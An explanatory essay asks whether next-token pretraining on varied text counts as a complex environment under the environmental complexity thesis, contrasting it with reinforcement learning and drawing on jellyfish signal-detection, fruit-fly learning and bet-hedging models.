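# Whether next-token prediction on diverse text counts as a complex environment

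## What are the two kinds of training, and what is the question?

A large language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run on such models. Developers train them mainly by next-token prediction. The model works through a huge body of existing text, and the training software repeatedly adjusts it to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. Developers call this first and longest stage pretraining. Reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, is a different method in which a system acts, receives rewards, and changes to earn more of them.

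Pretraining text is extremely varied. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, put the usual amount at trillions to tens of trillions of words and word-pieces, and mention that Google's Gemini trains on 140 languages. Dolma, an open collection they also describe, contains web pages, academic papers, computer code, books, encyclopedias and social media posts. No animal encounters nearly as many subjects in a lifetime. Yet the model's predictions don't affect what it sees next, because the text has already been written.

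That combination is awkward for the environmental complexity thesis, a well-known idea in the philosophy of biology. The thesis, which Godfrey-Smith (1996) set out in *Naturalism and teleology*, holds that the function of cognition is to let an agent deal with environmental complexity (roughly, variety in conditions that call for different responses). If minds are for dealing with varied conditions, does varied text put the same pressure on a language model? Or does the pressure depend on behaviour changing the situation the agent faces next, as happens for an animal but not in pretraining?

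The answer matters for safety. If variety alone produces flexible, goal-directed control, a system trained only to predict may not remain a tool that supplies probabilities for someone else to act on, and more varied text would increase the risk. If such control develops only when a system acts and is then affected by the results, it would have to come from later training, and people worried about it could focus on that stage.

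Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, reject the inference that a next-token predictor, by definition, only predicts tokens. They call it the redescription fallacy, because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same point with an analogy. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, and on one influential theory the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input, but a person doing arithmetic is thinking about neither. The analogy counts against the inference, but it gives much less support to the claim that a predictor will acquire goals, because the brain also moves the body, and those movements change what it senses.

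A proposal by the philosopher Patrick Butlin, reported by Millière and Buckner, also gives reason to expect the difference to matter. Butlin counts a system as an agent when it can learn to choose outputs for their instrumental value, meaning their worth as steps towards a later goal. Pretraining offers no obvious opportunity to learn this.

### Pretraining, step by step

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but this varies by language. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Given any stretch of text, the model returns a probability that each token in its fixed vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to one.

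Take the sentence "The ferry left before dawn." and suppose that a half-trained model produces the probabilities below. The numbers are invented.

| Context supplied | True next token | Probability given to it | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | ferry | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| The ferry | left | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The ferry left | before | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| The ferry left before | dawn | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The ferry left before dawn | . | 0.60 | 0.51 |

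The last column shows the penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. The penalty is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Probability given to other tokens, such as "noon", "the" and "lunch", affects the penalty only by leaving less for "dawn". The average penalty over the five positions is about 3.19, and training adjusts the model to reduce averages of this kind.

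It does so by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how input turns into output. For each weight, the software calculates whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the average loss on the current batch of text, then moves the weight slightly in that direction. After the adjustment, the model might give "dawn" a probability of 0.11 in the same place. The software then repeats the process with the next batch. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments put a good deal of knowledge into the weights, because much of what lowers the loss is information about the subject of the text. Jurafsky and Martin include the example of a sentence giving the square root of 4, where a model predicts the last word better if it has learned some arithmetic.

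At every position in the text, the model makes its prediction from the true history, never from its own earlier output. Suppose that after "The ferry" the model gives its highest probability, 0.2, to "was", but the actual next word is "left". The software discards "was", and the model makes its next prediction from "The ferry left". This is known as teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin).

They also compare pretraining to a parlour game that the mathematician Claude Shannon used around 1950 to measure how predictable English is. One player picks a passage and the other guesses it piece by piece. After each wrong guess, the first player reveals the right answer. A wrong guess counts against the guesser but doesn't change the passage.

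### Reinforcement learning as a loop

Reinforcement learning usually involves no passage of text. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes a learner that has to try actions to find out which ones yield reward, without being told which to take. The learner observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and a new state that depends partly on the action. The learner picks again from that new state, and the cycle repeats. The result is a history of state, action, reward, state, action, reward, and so on, most of which the learner has helped produce.

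An example from Sutton and Barto shows how this affects the value of an action. A robot whose battery is either high or low collects empty cans in an office. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, if the battery is low, go back to recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1, and going back to recharge gives 0. If the battery dies during a search, people have to rescue and recharge the robot, and the reward is −3.

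Suppose, using invented numbers, that a completed search brings in 2 cans on average, and that a search begun on a low battery succeeds 70 percent of the time and otherwise ends in a rescue, with a reward of −3. Searching from a low battery is then worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 on average, while recharging is worth 0, so a robot that looked only one step ahead would search. Over two steps, recharging and then searching is better, because it yields 0 + 2 = 2 on average, while searching twice yields 1.45. The first search is worth 0.5, and the second is worth 0.5 if the battery held out or 2 if a rescue has recharged it. Recharging earns nothing itself and is better only because of the state it leads to, so its value is instrumental. A learner that failed to pick this up would do badly at the task.

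Nothing in the ferry sentence works like that. Raising the probability of "left" lowers the loss at that position, but it cannot make "before" or "dawn" more likely to appear later. A model cannot get easier text later by accepting a higher loss early on.

Feedback also differs. In pretraining, the software provides the right answer at every position. The robot learns only how well its chosen action turned out, not how the others would have turned out, so it must sometimes try actions that may be worse than the best it knows. Sutton and Barto point out that this trade-off between exploring and exploiting does not arise at all in the purest forms of learning from given examples.

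### The two objectives in symbols

Pretraining looks for weights that make the following quantity small:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, $D$ is the distribution of text from which the developers draw, and $x$ is one sequence from it, with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$. The model makes $T$ predictions on that sequence (five in the ferry example). The probability that the model gives to the true next token, given the true earlier tokens, is $p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$, and the log loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over sequences drawn from $D$.

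Reinforcement learning looks for weights that make a different quantity large. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later training of language models, writes it in essentially this form:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The letter $\tau$ stands for a trajectory, a whole run of states and actions. In it, $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action taken there, and $r(s_t, a_t)$ the reward that results. $T$ is now the number of steps in the run. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less: with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward three steps away counts for about 73 percent of its face value. What remains is $q_\theta$, the distribution from which the trajectories come, and it breaks down like this:

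$$q_\theta(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The environment determines $\rho_0$, the probability of each starting state, and $P$, the probability of each new state given the old state and the action. The system determines the third factor, its policy $\pi_\theta$, which is the probability that it takes each action in each state.

The two kinds of training differ in where $\theta$ appears. In the pretraining objective, it appears only inside the brackets, so changing the weights changes the model's score on the text but leaves $D$ the same. In reinforcement learning, $\theta$ appears under the averaging sign instead, so changing the weights changes which situations come up. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise the total by steering the system into states where reward is easy to get, which pretraining cannot do.

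The objectives also define success differently. The university lecture notes *RLHF and Alignment* describe pretraining as imitation of the corpus "without any notion of task performance". On a web page full of wrong sums, a model gets the lowest loss by predicting the wrong answers, whereas a reward can depend on whether the answers are right.

### Today's assistants get both

Very few people use a model that has only been pretrained. Lambert illustrates how such a model behaves with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B fills in George W. Bush, continues with the governor of Florida, and then produces fragments that look like entries from a web page of dates. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

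Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It usually starts with instruction tuning, which is still next-token prediction, but on a curated set of instructions and responses, with loss counted only on the responses. Next, developers collect judgements about which of two answers is better and train the model to produce the preferred kind, often by reinforcement learning with rewards from a second model trained to imitate those judgements. Many then add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's book, gives an example in which the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20 and earns a reward of 1 if its response ends in 77.

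These stages vary in how much of the full loop they contain. In the usual set-up for learning from human preferences, Lambert explains, an episode consists of one prompt and one response, and the response does not affect which prompt comes next. The model therefore influences its later inputs only within its own answer, where each token it writes becomes context for the next. Agents, meaning models that call other programs such as search engines, are closer to the can-collecting robot. In a run that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, a search for "Front Row" fails and returns a list of similar titles. The model then searches for one of those titles and finds what it needs, so its second query depends on the result of its first.

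Reinforcement learning has grown relative to pretraining since early 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made training on checkable answers popular. By Lambert's figures, R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million hours spent pretraining its base model. Some recent recipes, including DeepSeek V4's, put more than ten specialist models through their own extensive reinforcement learning before merging their skills into a single system.

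The question is therefore about pretraining and what it leaves in the weights for later stages to build on. A finished assistant that plans and pursues goals is poor evidence either way, because it has had both kinds of training. Models that have only been pretrained are better evidence, as are comparisons of the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

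## What makes an environment complex for an organism?

The plausibility of the environmental complexity thesis depends on what "function", "cognition" and "complexity" mean. In *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, Seth explains how Godfrey-Smith uses these words in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*. The function of a trait is the effect that explains why organisms have it, usually because selection favoured ancestors in which it had that effect. Cognition is a set of capacities that includes perception, memory, decision making and some internal representation of the world. Complexity is heterogeneity, or having many different states, whereas Godfrey-Smith writes that "something is simple when it is all the same".

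By that definition almost everything is complex in some respect. A beach contains millions of differently shaped grains of sand, but a gull walking across it has no reason to treat one grain differently from another. The location of the crabs does matter to the gull. *Adaptive plasticity* (Godfrey-Smith, 1996) considers only differences that affect what the organism should do. An organism faces an environment with several possible states, and the right choice in one state is the wrong choice in another. It has only imperfect information about which state it is in. The problem is to determine when the organism should adjust its behaviour to that information and when it should ignore the information and always do the same thing.

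The book gives two requirements for cognition to have a role, both of which Seth quotes. Hidden conditions that affect the organism's well-being must vary, and they must have a stable relation to a cue, something the organism can observe. The jellyfish *Copula sivickisi* meets both requirements when it hunts glowing plankton, an example from *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2024). The plankton move around, and their light reliably shows where they are. The jellyfish could find them without using the light if they never moved, and the light would be no help if it came just as often from empty water.

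Seth stresses that, according to the thesis, environmental complexity is necessary but not sufficient for cognition. Organisms often cope with variety without tracking it. For example, poison protects an animal from predators whether or not it notices them, although producing the poison uses resources even when no predator is near. Whether an organism benefits from tracking its environment depends on how a fixed strategy like this compares with responding to a cue, and this comparison can be expressed mathematically.

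### When a cue is worth using

*The signal detection model* (1996), a later chapter of Godfrey-Smith's book, adds two complications: flexibility has drawbacks of its own, and organisms can change how reliable their cues are. Turner and colleagues also use signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. In their model, sensors and decision rules evolve together.

The running example is *Aglantha digitale*, a jellyfish that escapes predators by swimming fast. A predator is present with probability $p$. The jellyfish feels a touch of some intensity and either flees or stays, so there are four possible results, depending on its choice and whether a predator is present.

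| | Predator present | Predator absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flees | Hit, payoff $v_h$ | False alarm, payoff $v_f$ |
| Stays | Miss, payoff $v_m$ | Correct rejection, payoff $v_c$ |

A hit is worth more than a miss, and a correct rejection is worth more than a false alarm. The touch is a noisy cue whose intensity follows a bell curve centred at 0 when no predator is there and at $y$ when one is. The distance $y$ is the sensor's discrimination. At $y = 0$ the two curves coincide and the touch carries no information. Each unit of $y$ takes an amount $k$ of energy that the animal could have used for something else.

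The jellyfish flees when the touch is stronger than a threshold. An unbiased threshold is halfway between the two centres, at $y/2$, and the bias $x$ is the actual threshold minus $y/2$. Turner and colleagues call the animal gullible when $x$ is negative, because it flees on weak evidence, and fastidious when $x$ is positive, because it waits for strong evidence.

Its rival is a jellyfish without touch receptors that always swims fast. The rival never gets caught dawdling, but it wastes energy whenever no predator is about. Compared with this rival, a cue user gains every time it correctly stays put and loses every time it misses a predator. Write $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $z$. The cue user correctly stays put with probability $\Phi(x + y/2)$ when there is no predator, and misses a predator with probability $\Phi(x - y/2)$ when there is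 one. Cue users therefore spread when

$$(v_c - v_f)(1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(x + \tfrac{y}{2}\right) - (v_h - v_m)\,p\,\Phi\!\left(x - \tfrac{y}{2}\right) > ky$$

Dividing through by $(v_h - v_m)p$, the overall cost of missing predators, gives a shorter condition:

$$\gamma\,\Phi\!\left(x + \tfrac{y}{2}\right) - \Phi\!\left(x - \tfrac{y}{2}\right) > \kappa y, \qquad \gamma = \frac{(v_c - v_f)(1-p)}{(v_h - v_m)\,p}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{k}{(v_h - v_m)\,p}$$

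The sensor cost on the new scale is $\kappa$. The model measures complexity by the ratio $\gamma$ (unrelated to the discount factor in reinforcement learning), which divides the animal's potential loss from false alarms by its potential loss from misses, each weighted by how often the chance of that mistake arises. The model assumes that always fleeing beats always staying, so $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Near 1, the two mistakes lead to about the same weighted loss, and no single response works well all the time. Near 0, hardly anything matters except predators, and constant flight is close to the best policy.

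The table works the condition out for a few invented cases, all with $\kappa = 0.05$.

| Complexity $\gamma$ | Bias $x$ | Discrimination $y$ | Left side | Sensor cost $\kappa y$ | Do cue users spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.037 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.3 | −0.6 | 2 | 0.142 | 0.10 | Yes |

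The first two rows describe the same animal, with an unbiased threshold and a weak sensor. It correctly stays put 69 percent of the time and misses 31 percent of predators. At $\gamma = 0.8$ the left side is 0.8 × 0.691 − 0.309, or about 0.245, which is well above the cost. At $\gamma = 0.3$ it is negative, so the animal would do better to ignore the touch even if the sensor cost were zero. This animal breaks even at a complexity of about 0.52.

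Bias can make up for a poor sensor. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the unbiased animal narrowly fails, but one that flees on fainter touches succeeds. If predators are present half the time, the biased animal makes more mistakes, 35 percent compared with 31 percent, but fewer of them are the more harmful kind. Turner and colleagues conclude that crude early sensors may have held back the evolution of cognition less than theorists had supposed. In simpler environments fewer combinations of sensor and bias work, and evolution cannot proceed until a mutant happens to have a suitable one.

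An observer couldn't measure complexity in this sense by looking at the environment alone. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a predator is present a quarter of the time and the payoffs are 70 for a hit, 35 for a miss, 10 for a correct rejection and 0 for a false alarm, so $\gamma$ is 0.86. If the predators become deadlier and the payoff for a miss drops to 0, $\gamma$ falls to 0.43. Predators come and go as before, but one of the two states now matters far more than the other. The outcome depends on the population's history. If its sensors and thresholds already control errors well, selection improves the sensors further, because mistakes now do more harm. If not, animals that ignore the cue take over.

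The model is much narrower than the thesis. It has only two states and two actions, so $\gamma$ measures how evenly the stakes are spread rather than how many different situations there are. The animals also inherit their rule for using the cue and never learn a new one.

### When learning pays

An organism can rely on inherited rules as long as cues mean the same thing in every generation and there aren't too many of them. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, describe a general consensus that learning evolves only if conditions change between generations, making inherited responses outdated, but stay stable enough within a lifetime for what an organism learns to remain useful.

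The biologists Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens tested these ideas by letting fruit flies evolve in the laboratory. In their first experiment, published as *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009), flies chose where to lay their eggs and could learn which site to avoid from experience with quinine, a bitter substance. Over 30 generations, the experimenters varied how consistently the same choice was the right one (the fixity of the best action) and how well a fly's own experience indicated the right choice (the reliability of experience).

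A hypothetical example shows why both should matter. Suppose site A is the right choice in nine generations out of ten, and experience points to the right site seven times out of ten. A fly with an inborn preference for A is right more often than a fly that learns. If A is right in only six generations out of ten and experience is just as reliable, the learner does better. In *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, the doctoral thesis behind these experiments, Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) found that how often the same choice was right and how reliable experience was together determined when learning evolved.

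The second experiment tested which cues flies would learn about. The egg-laying sites now differed in both smell and colour, as the blog post *“Prepared learning” in bats* (2016) describes. Smell was the better guide to where the quinine had been in some populations, and colour was in others. After 40 generations, flies learned better about the cue that had been more reliable for their population. Dunlap told the university's news site, UMSL (2014), that the key variable was the "statistical reliability of the association between stimulus, action and consequence".

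These results are unusually direct because the experimenters set the reliability themselves instead of guessing at an animal's evolutionary past. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, a later review, describes the literature of direct tests as still small and notes that "change" means quite different things in different models. Cognition on the Wing, the website of Dunlap's laboratory, reports that the laboratory lost the evolved flies when it shut down during the pandemic.

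In Dridi and Lehmann's own model, learning can evolve without one of the two supposed requirements. The environment is the same for every generation, but learning can still evolve because there are more situations than an animal can store responses to. The animal has $m$ memory slots. An innate slot holds the correct response to one stimulus from birth. An open slot holds a response learned from recent experience, which the animal forgets if the stimulus doesn't come up again soon enough. The environment contains $N_s$ stimuli, but at any time the animal meets only a block of $N_b$ of them. At each step the block changes with probability $s$, and then one stimulus from the current block comes up. A correct response earns $C$, a learned response earns $L$ on average, and a guess earns $U$, with $L$ between $C$ and $U$.

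Now take a population whose slots are all innate and introduce a mutant with one open slot. The mutant does better when

$$\left[\frac{1-s}{N_b} + \frac{s}{N_s}\right](N_s - m + 1)(L - U) > C - U$$

The term in square brackets is the probability that the same stimulus comes up twice in a row, because a single open slot can reach back only one stimulus. The next factor is the number of stimuli for which the mutant has no innate response. The right-hand side is what the mutant gives up, which is a guaranteed correct response to one stimulus.

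Dridi and Lehmann's figures use $m = 20$, $C = 10$, $U = 1$ and, among other values, $L = 5.5$. If we also set $s = 0.1$, then with 40 stimuli in blocks of 10 the left side is 8.7 and the right side is 9, so learning just fails to spread. With 400 stimuli in blocks of 10, the left side rises to about 155 and learning spreads. But if all 400 stimuli belong to one block, the left side drops to 4.3 and learning fails again, even though the total variety is the same. A learner with limited memory benefits from a world that is varied overall but fairly narrow at any one time, so that things recur before it has forgotten them.

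The full model, in which any number of slots can be open, gives similar results. The best share of memory to leave open for learning grows with the number of stimuli and is largest when blocks are of moderate size. If learned responses are nearly as good as innate ones, the best design can be one with no innate responses. Since animals like that apparently don't exist, Dridi and Lehmann suspect that something keeps real learning from becoming so efficient.

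A population may fail to evolve learning even in a varied environment where learning would be useful. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* reports simulations in which animals lose foraging time while they learn. When the simulations started from random networks, the learning period could shrink to zero, because learning was useless until the networks had evolved enough to benefit from it. Learning persisted across a broad range of environments when the period was fixed at 20 learning episodes for the first 10,000 generations and only then allowed to evolve.

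### Objections to the thesis

Some critics doubt that variety is the right thing to measure. Seth mentions that the relationship between heterogeneity and unpredictability is disputed, a point associated with the biologist Daniel McShea, who responded to the book in *Unpredictability! and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1997). For example, an animal living between the tidemarks faces two very different conditions every day, but they arrive on a regular schedule, so an internal clock would let it cope without sensing its surroundings.

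The objection is fair for the first condition, because variation creates a need for cues only if the organism can't anticipate it in some simpler way. Turner and colleagues likewise find that animals should invest in good sensors and act on what they detect when predators are present about half the time, which is when guessing is hardest. But unpredictability can't replace variety altogether. In Dridi and Lehmann's model, a less predictable run of stimuli makes learning less useful, and in the fly experiments learning depended on experience being reliable. The state of the world has to be uncertain beforehand while the link between cue and state stays stable, which Godfrey-Smith's second condition already requires of the link.

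Another doubt, connected with Sober's (1997) *Is the Mind an Adaptation for Coping with Environmental Complexity?*, is whether the thesis explains enough. Every environment varies in countless ways, so complexity alone can't explain why monkeys have elaborate minds and barnacles don't. A Times Higher Education reviewer complained that Godfrey-Smith paid far too little attention to the social brain hypothesis, which holds that primate brains evolved mainly to handle the problems of social life.

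A defender of the thesis can reply that other animals are part of the environment too. A rival's intentions are a hidden condition, and its posture and calls are cues to them. That is true, but broadening the thesis this way makes it explain less about any particular mind. The thesis is more useful when it is turned into testable predictions. Dridi and Lehmann predict that species with larger ranges, sharper senses and longer lives should be better learners, because they encounter and distinguish more stimuli. *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* (2017) uses the thesis to propose a way to identify, from genomes and signalling systems, the bacteria most likely to behave in complex ways.

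Seth's own criticism matters more for inferring what is inside an organism from its environment. Selection acts on what an organism does, and complicated behaviour doesn't require complicated machinery. In an example Seth borrows from Herbert Simon, an ant crosses a beach by following one rule, which is to go right if there is a clump of sand to its left and left if there is one to its right. Its path looks intricate, but the intricacy comes from the beach. So for Seth, the thesis doesn't justify inferring that an animal in a complex environment must have a psychological mechanism instead of a simpler physiological one.

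This doesn't undermine the claim about function, and Seth says explicitly that it isn't meant to. The remedy is to examine the mechanism directly, which is easy in simulations, and Seth describes two. Randall Beer evolved agents that had to centre themselves under falling circles and avoid falling diamonds, and found that they told the shapes apart through a subtle interaction between sensory input and internal state. Biró and Ziemke evolved agents that located objects in a walled arena. The activity in their networks often fell into clusters that matched searching, tracking and avoiding, so in that case the mechanism did resemble the behaviour.

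Fred Keijzer and Argyris Arnellos (2017), in *The animal sensorimotor organization*, object that an animal can respond to a predator only if it already has a body that moves as a unit, which requires many cells to contract in a coordinated way. On their account, early nervous systems arose to coordinate these contractions, and sensitivity to large-scale features of the surroundings came with that coordination. Complexity inside the body, more than outside it, would then explain an animal's basic ability to act.

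If they are right, the thesis covers less of evolutionary history than it seems to, though it could still explain what happened once animals had such bodies. The formal models are open to the same criticism, because they explain how a system comes to select among responses it already has. Turner's jellyfish can swim away before it has evolved any sense of touch, and Dridi and Lehmann's animals start with a set of actions to choose from.

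### What to check in any environment

In these models, an organism's behaviour doesn't affect its later inputs. Turner's jellyfish doesn't make predators rarer by fleeing, and the stimuli in Dridi and Lehmann's model come up in the same order whatever the animal does. Both sets of modellers know that this is a simplification. Dridi and Lehmann note that real animals partly control what they encounter, and Godfrey-Smith prefers a version of the thesis, taken from John Dewey, in which organisms solve problems by changing their surroundings. But using cues and learning can be beneficial without this influence. The models do require a payoff that depends on both the organism's response and the state of the world.

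With the correction about unpredictability, the biology gives six conditions to check:

1. Hidden conditions vary, in ways that a fixed timetable or rule would not anticipate.
2. Different conditions call for different responses, and the stakes are even enough that no single response does nearly as well everywhere.
3. Something observable carries reliable information about the hidden condition.
4. Fixed responses run out, either because there are more situations than the system can store answers for or because the right answers change.
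5. Situations recur before the system forgets them, and the links between cues and conditions last long enough for it to use what it has learned.
6. The benefit exceeds the cost of sensing, storing and processing, even for the first crude version.

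## Does a varied body of text meet the same conditions?

Varied text mostly meets the same conditions. The hidden conditions for a predictor are the facts about any passage that a reader cannot observe directly, such as its subject, who wrote it and what that person knew. These vary enormously across a collection like Dolma, and they don't follow a schedule that a model could use to anticipate them.

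Different hidden conditions also call for different predictions. The word "card" is likely after "gift" in English text, but not in German, where *Gift* means poison. Log loss uses the same formula at every position, so errors on German count as much as errors on English. A model that ignored the context and predicted each token at its overall frequency would do badly at almost every position.

The cues are the preceding words. Three or four words are usually enough to identify a text's language, but other predictions depend on evidence from a whole book. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) borrows an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about a murder mystery that ends by naming the criminal. A model that can predict the name must have worked out from the evidence who did it. The novelist may have chosen the murderer first and written the clues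 afterwards, without ever making that inference. Predicting a text can therefore require more inference than writing it did.

Stored responses can cover only a tiny fraction of possible contexts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible contexts of ten tokens, while even a very large training corpus has only around 10<sup>13</sup> tokens. The right answers also sometimes change from one text to the next. Finzi and colleagues imitated this in an experiment with sequences of 512 symbols. Each symbol depended only on the one before it, according to a table of probabilities that was new for every sequence. The model received part of the table at the start, and to predict well it had to use that part and estimate the rest from the sequence so far. Its final loss matched the theoretical value for doing both, although the program that generated the data did no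 estimation. This is a simple case of in-context learning, in which a model adapts to a new task from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights.

In Dridi and Lehmann's model, learning did best in a world that was varied overall but narrow at any one time. Text is like that, since a document usually keeps to one language and one subject. What a model picks up in the first paragraph therefore still helps in the tenth. Grammar and common facts come up again in millions of other documents, and the corpus doesn't change during training. Rare facts are much less certain to recur, since they may come up only a handful of times.

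The remaining condition is that the benefit of using a cue must justify the resources it takes. Putting prediction and natural selection in the same units helps show how much a cue benefits a predictor.

### Log loss and the growth of a lineage

Many desert plants live for a single year, and seeds that germinate in a drought year die without reproducing. A lineage can survive if only some of its seeds germinate each year, a strategy biologists call bet-hedging. Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in *The fitness value of information*, use a simplified version of this to show how closely fitness and information are related.

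Suppose that the environment is in state $e$ with probability $p(e)$ each year, and that everyone in the lineage meets the same state. There is one type of organism suited to each state. Matching individuals leave $d_e$ offspring each, and all the others die. If the lineage produces type $e$ in the proportion $x(e)$, a year in state $e$ multiplies its numbers by $d_e\,x(e)$. Over $N$ years, state $e$ comes up about $N p(e)$ times, so the lineage grows by a factor of

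$$\prod_e \big(d_e\, x(e)\big)^{N p(e)}$$

Taking the logarithm and dividing by $N$ gives the long-run growth rate per generation:

$$g(x) = \sum_e p(e)\log_2 d_e \;-\; \left[-\sum_e p(e)\log_2 x(e)\right]$$

The first sum does not depend on the mix of types. The expression in brackets is the average log loss of a forecaster who gives each state $e$ the probability $x(e)$. So the growth rate is a constant minus this average loss, and the mix that makes the lineage grow fastest is also the forecast with the lowest loss.

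The loss itself splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_e p(e)\log_2 x(e) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,x)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy, which measures how uncertain the state is. $D(p\,\|\,x)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the mix is from the true probabilities and is zero only when the two are equal. The best lineage therefore produces each type in proportion to the probability of its state, regardless of how many offspring each type leaves.

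In the table, the two states have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and individuals that match the state leave 7 offspring in the first and 3.5 in the second, as in one of Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues' examples. Logarithms are to base 2, so the units are bits. The average loss of 3.19 nats on the ferry sentence is 4.6 bits.

| Share of type 1 | Log loss (bits) | Growth rate (bits) | Growth factor per generation |
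|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.51 | 2.84 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 1.63 | 3.09 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 2.65 |
| 1.0 | Infinite | Extinction | 0 |
| Perfect cue, always the right type | 0 | 2.51 | 5.69 |

A lineage entirely of type 1 averages the most offspring per individual in a single year, 4.9 compared with 3.7 for the 0.7 mix, but it dies out the first time the other state occurs.

A cue that always revealed the state would be worth 0.88 bits per generation, the entropy of the state. A less reliable cue is worth the mutual information between cue and state, which is the amount by which the cue reduces uncertainty about the state. A cue that is right nine times out of ten in either state is worth 0.46 bits. The lineage should then produce 95 percent type 1 after one reading and 21 percent after the other.

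In pretraining, the state is the next token, the cue is the preceding context, and the share of each type is the probability the model gives each token. A model that gives "dawn" a probability of 0.10 is like a lineage in which a tenth of the members are ready for dawn. The growth rate becomes a constant minus the pretraining loss. When a model learns to extract a feature of the context, the loss falls by the amount of information that feature provides about the next token, just as a cue raises a lineage's growth rate.

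In this comparison, a language model corresponds to a whole lineage, and nothing in a training run corresponds to births and deaths. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, therefore treats a single run as something like an organism's development. Selection in the strict sense takes place between finished models, which developers copy, fine-tune or abandon. In the paper's framework, pretraining and evolution approach the same optimum by different routes.

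The equation also assumes that everyone in the lineage receives the same cue. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019), in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, found that when individuals sense a signal separately, it increases fitness by more than its mutual information, on average, because selection favours those that happened to receive a better signal. A language model fits the shared version, since all its probabilities come from one reading of the context. The biological model also draws each year's state independently, which is obviously wrong for words. This makes little difference, because every prediction is conditional on the words before it and the losses still add up.

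The assumption that a mismatch is fatal matters more. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues prove that when organisms can survive a mismatch, the mutual information is only an upper limit on a cue's value. In another of their examples, matching individuals leave 5 or 3 offspring and mismatched ones leave 1. With the same probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the best share of type 1 rises to 0.975 and a perfect cue is worth only 0.47 bits. Once the more common state has a probability above 5/7, the best lineage stops hedging and produces only the type that matches it. A model scored by log loss is always penalized for ignoring rare outcomes in this way, because it needs accurate probabilities for them as well as for common ones. In this respect, text is a stricter environment than many that animals live in.

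As in the jellyfish model, nothing the organisms do affects which state comes next.

### Which differences a predictor has to track

Tokens are only the visible part of the environment. Dalla Riva works out which hidden conditions behind the tokens a predictor must distinguish. The analysis starts with a finite set of world states, each of which determines how likely every token is in every context. A model sorts these states into groups and can make the best possible predictions for each group, but must treat all the states within a group alike.

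The lowest loss that it can achieve is then

$$L^* = H(Y \mid C, W) + I(Y; W \mid C, G)$$

where $W$ is the world state, $C$ the context, $Y$ the next token and $G$ the group. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even for a predictor that knew the exact state. The second is the excess loss, which is the information about the next token that the model has thrown away by knowing only the group.

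Dalla Riva proves that the excess is zero exactly when the model distinguishes every pair of states that the training contexts separate. A context separates two states if they give different next-token probabilities in that context. The best prediction for a group of states that the model does not distinguish is the weighted average of the predictions for each state. The excess measures how far those predictions are from the average, so it is zero only if they all agree.

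Suppose a token has probability 0.9 in one state and 0.1 in another, and the states are equally likely. A model that merges the states can do no better than assign it 0.5, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. A model that distinguishes them has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so merging adds 0.53 bits. If the difference matters in only one context in 1,000, merging adds about 0.0005 bits per token on average.

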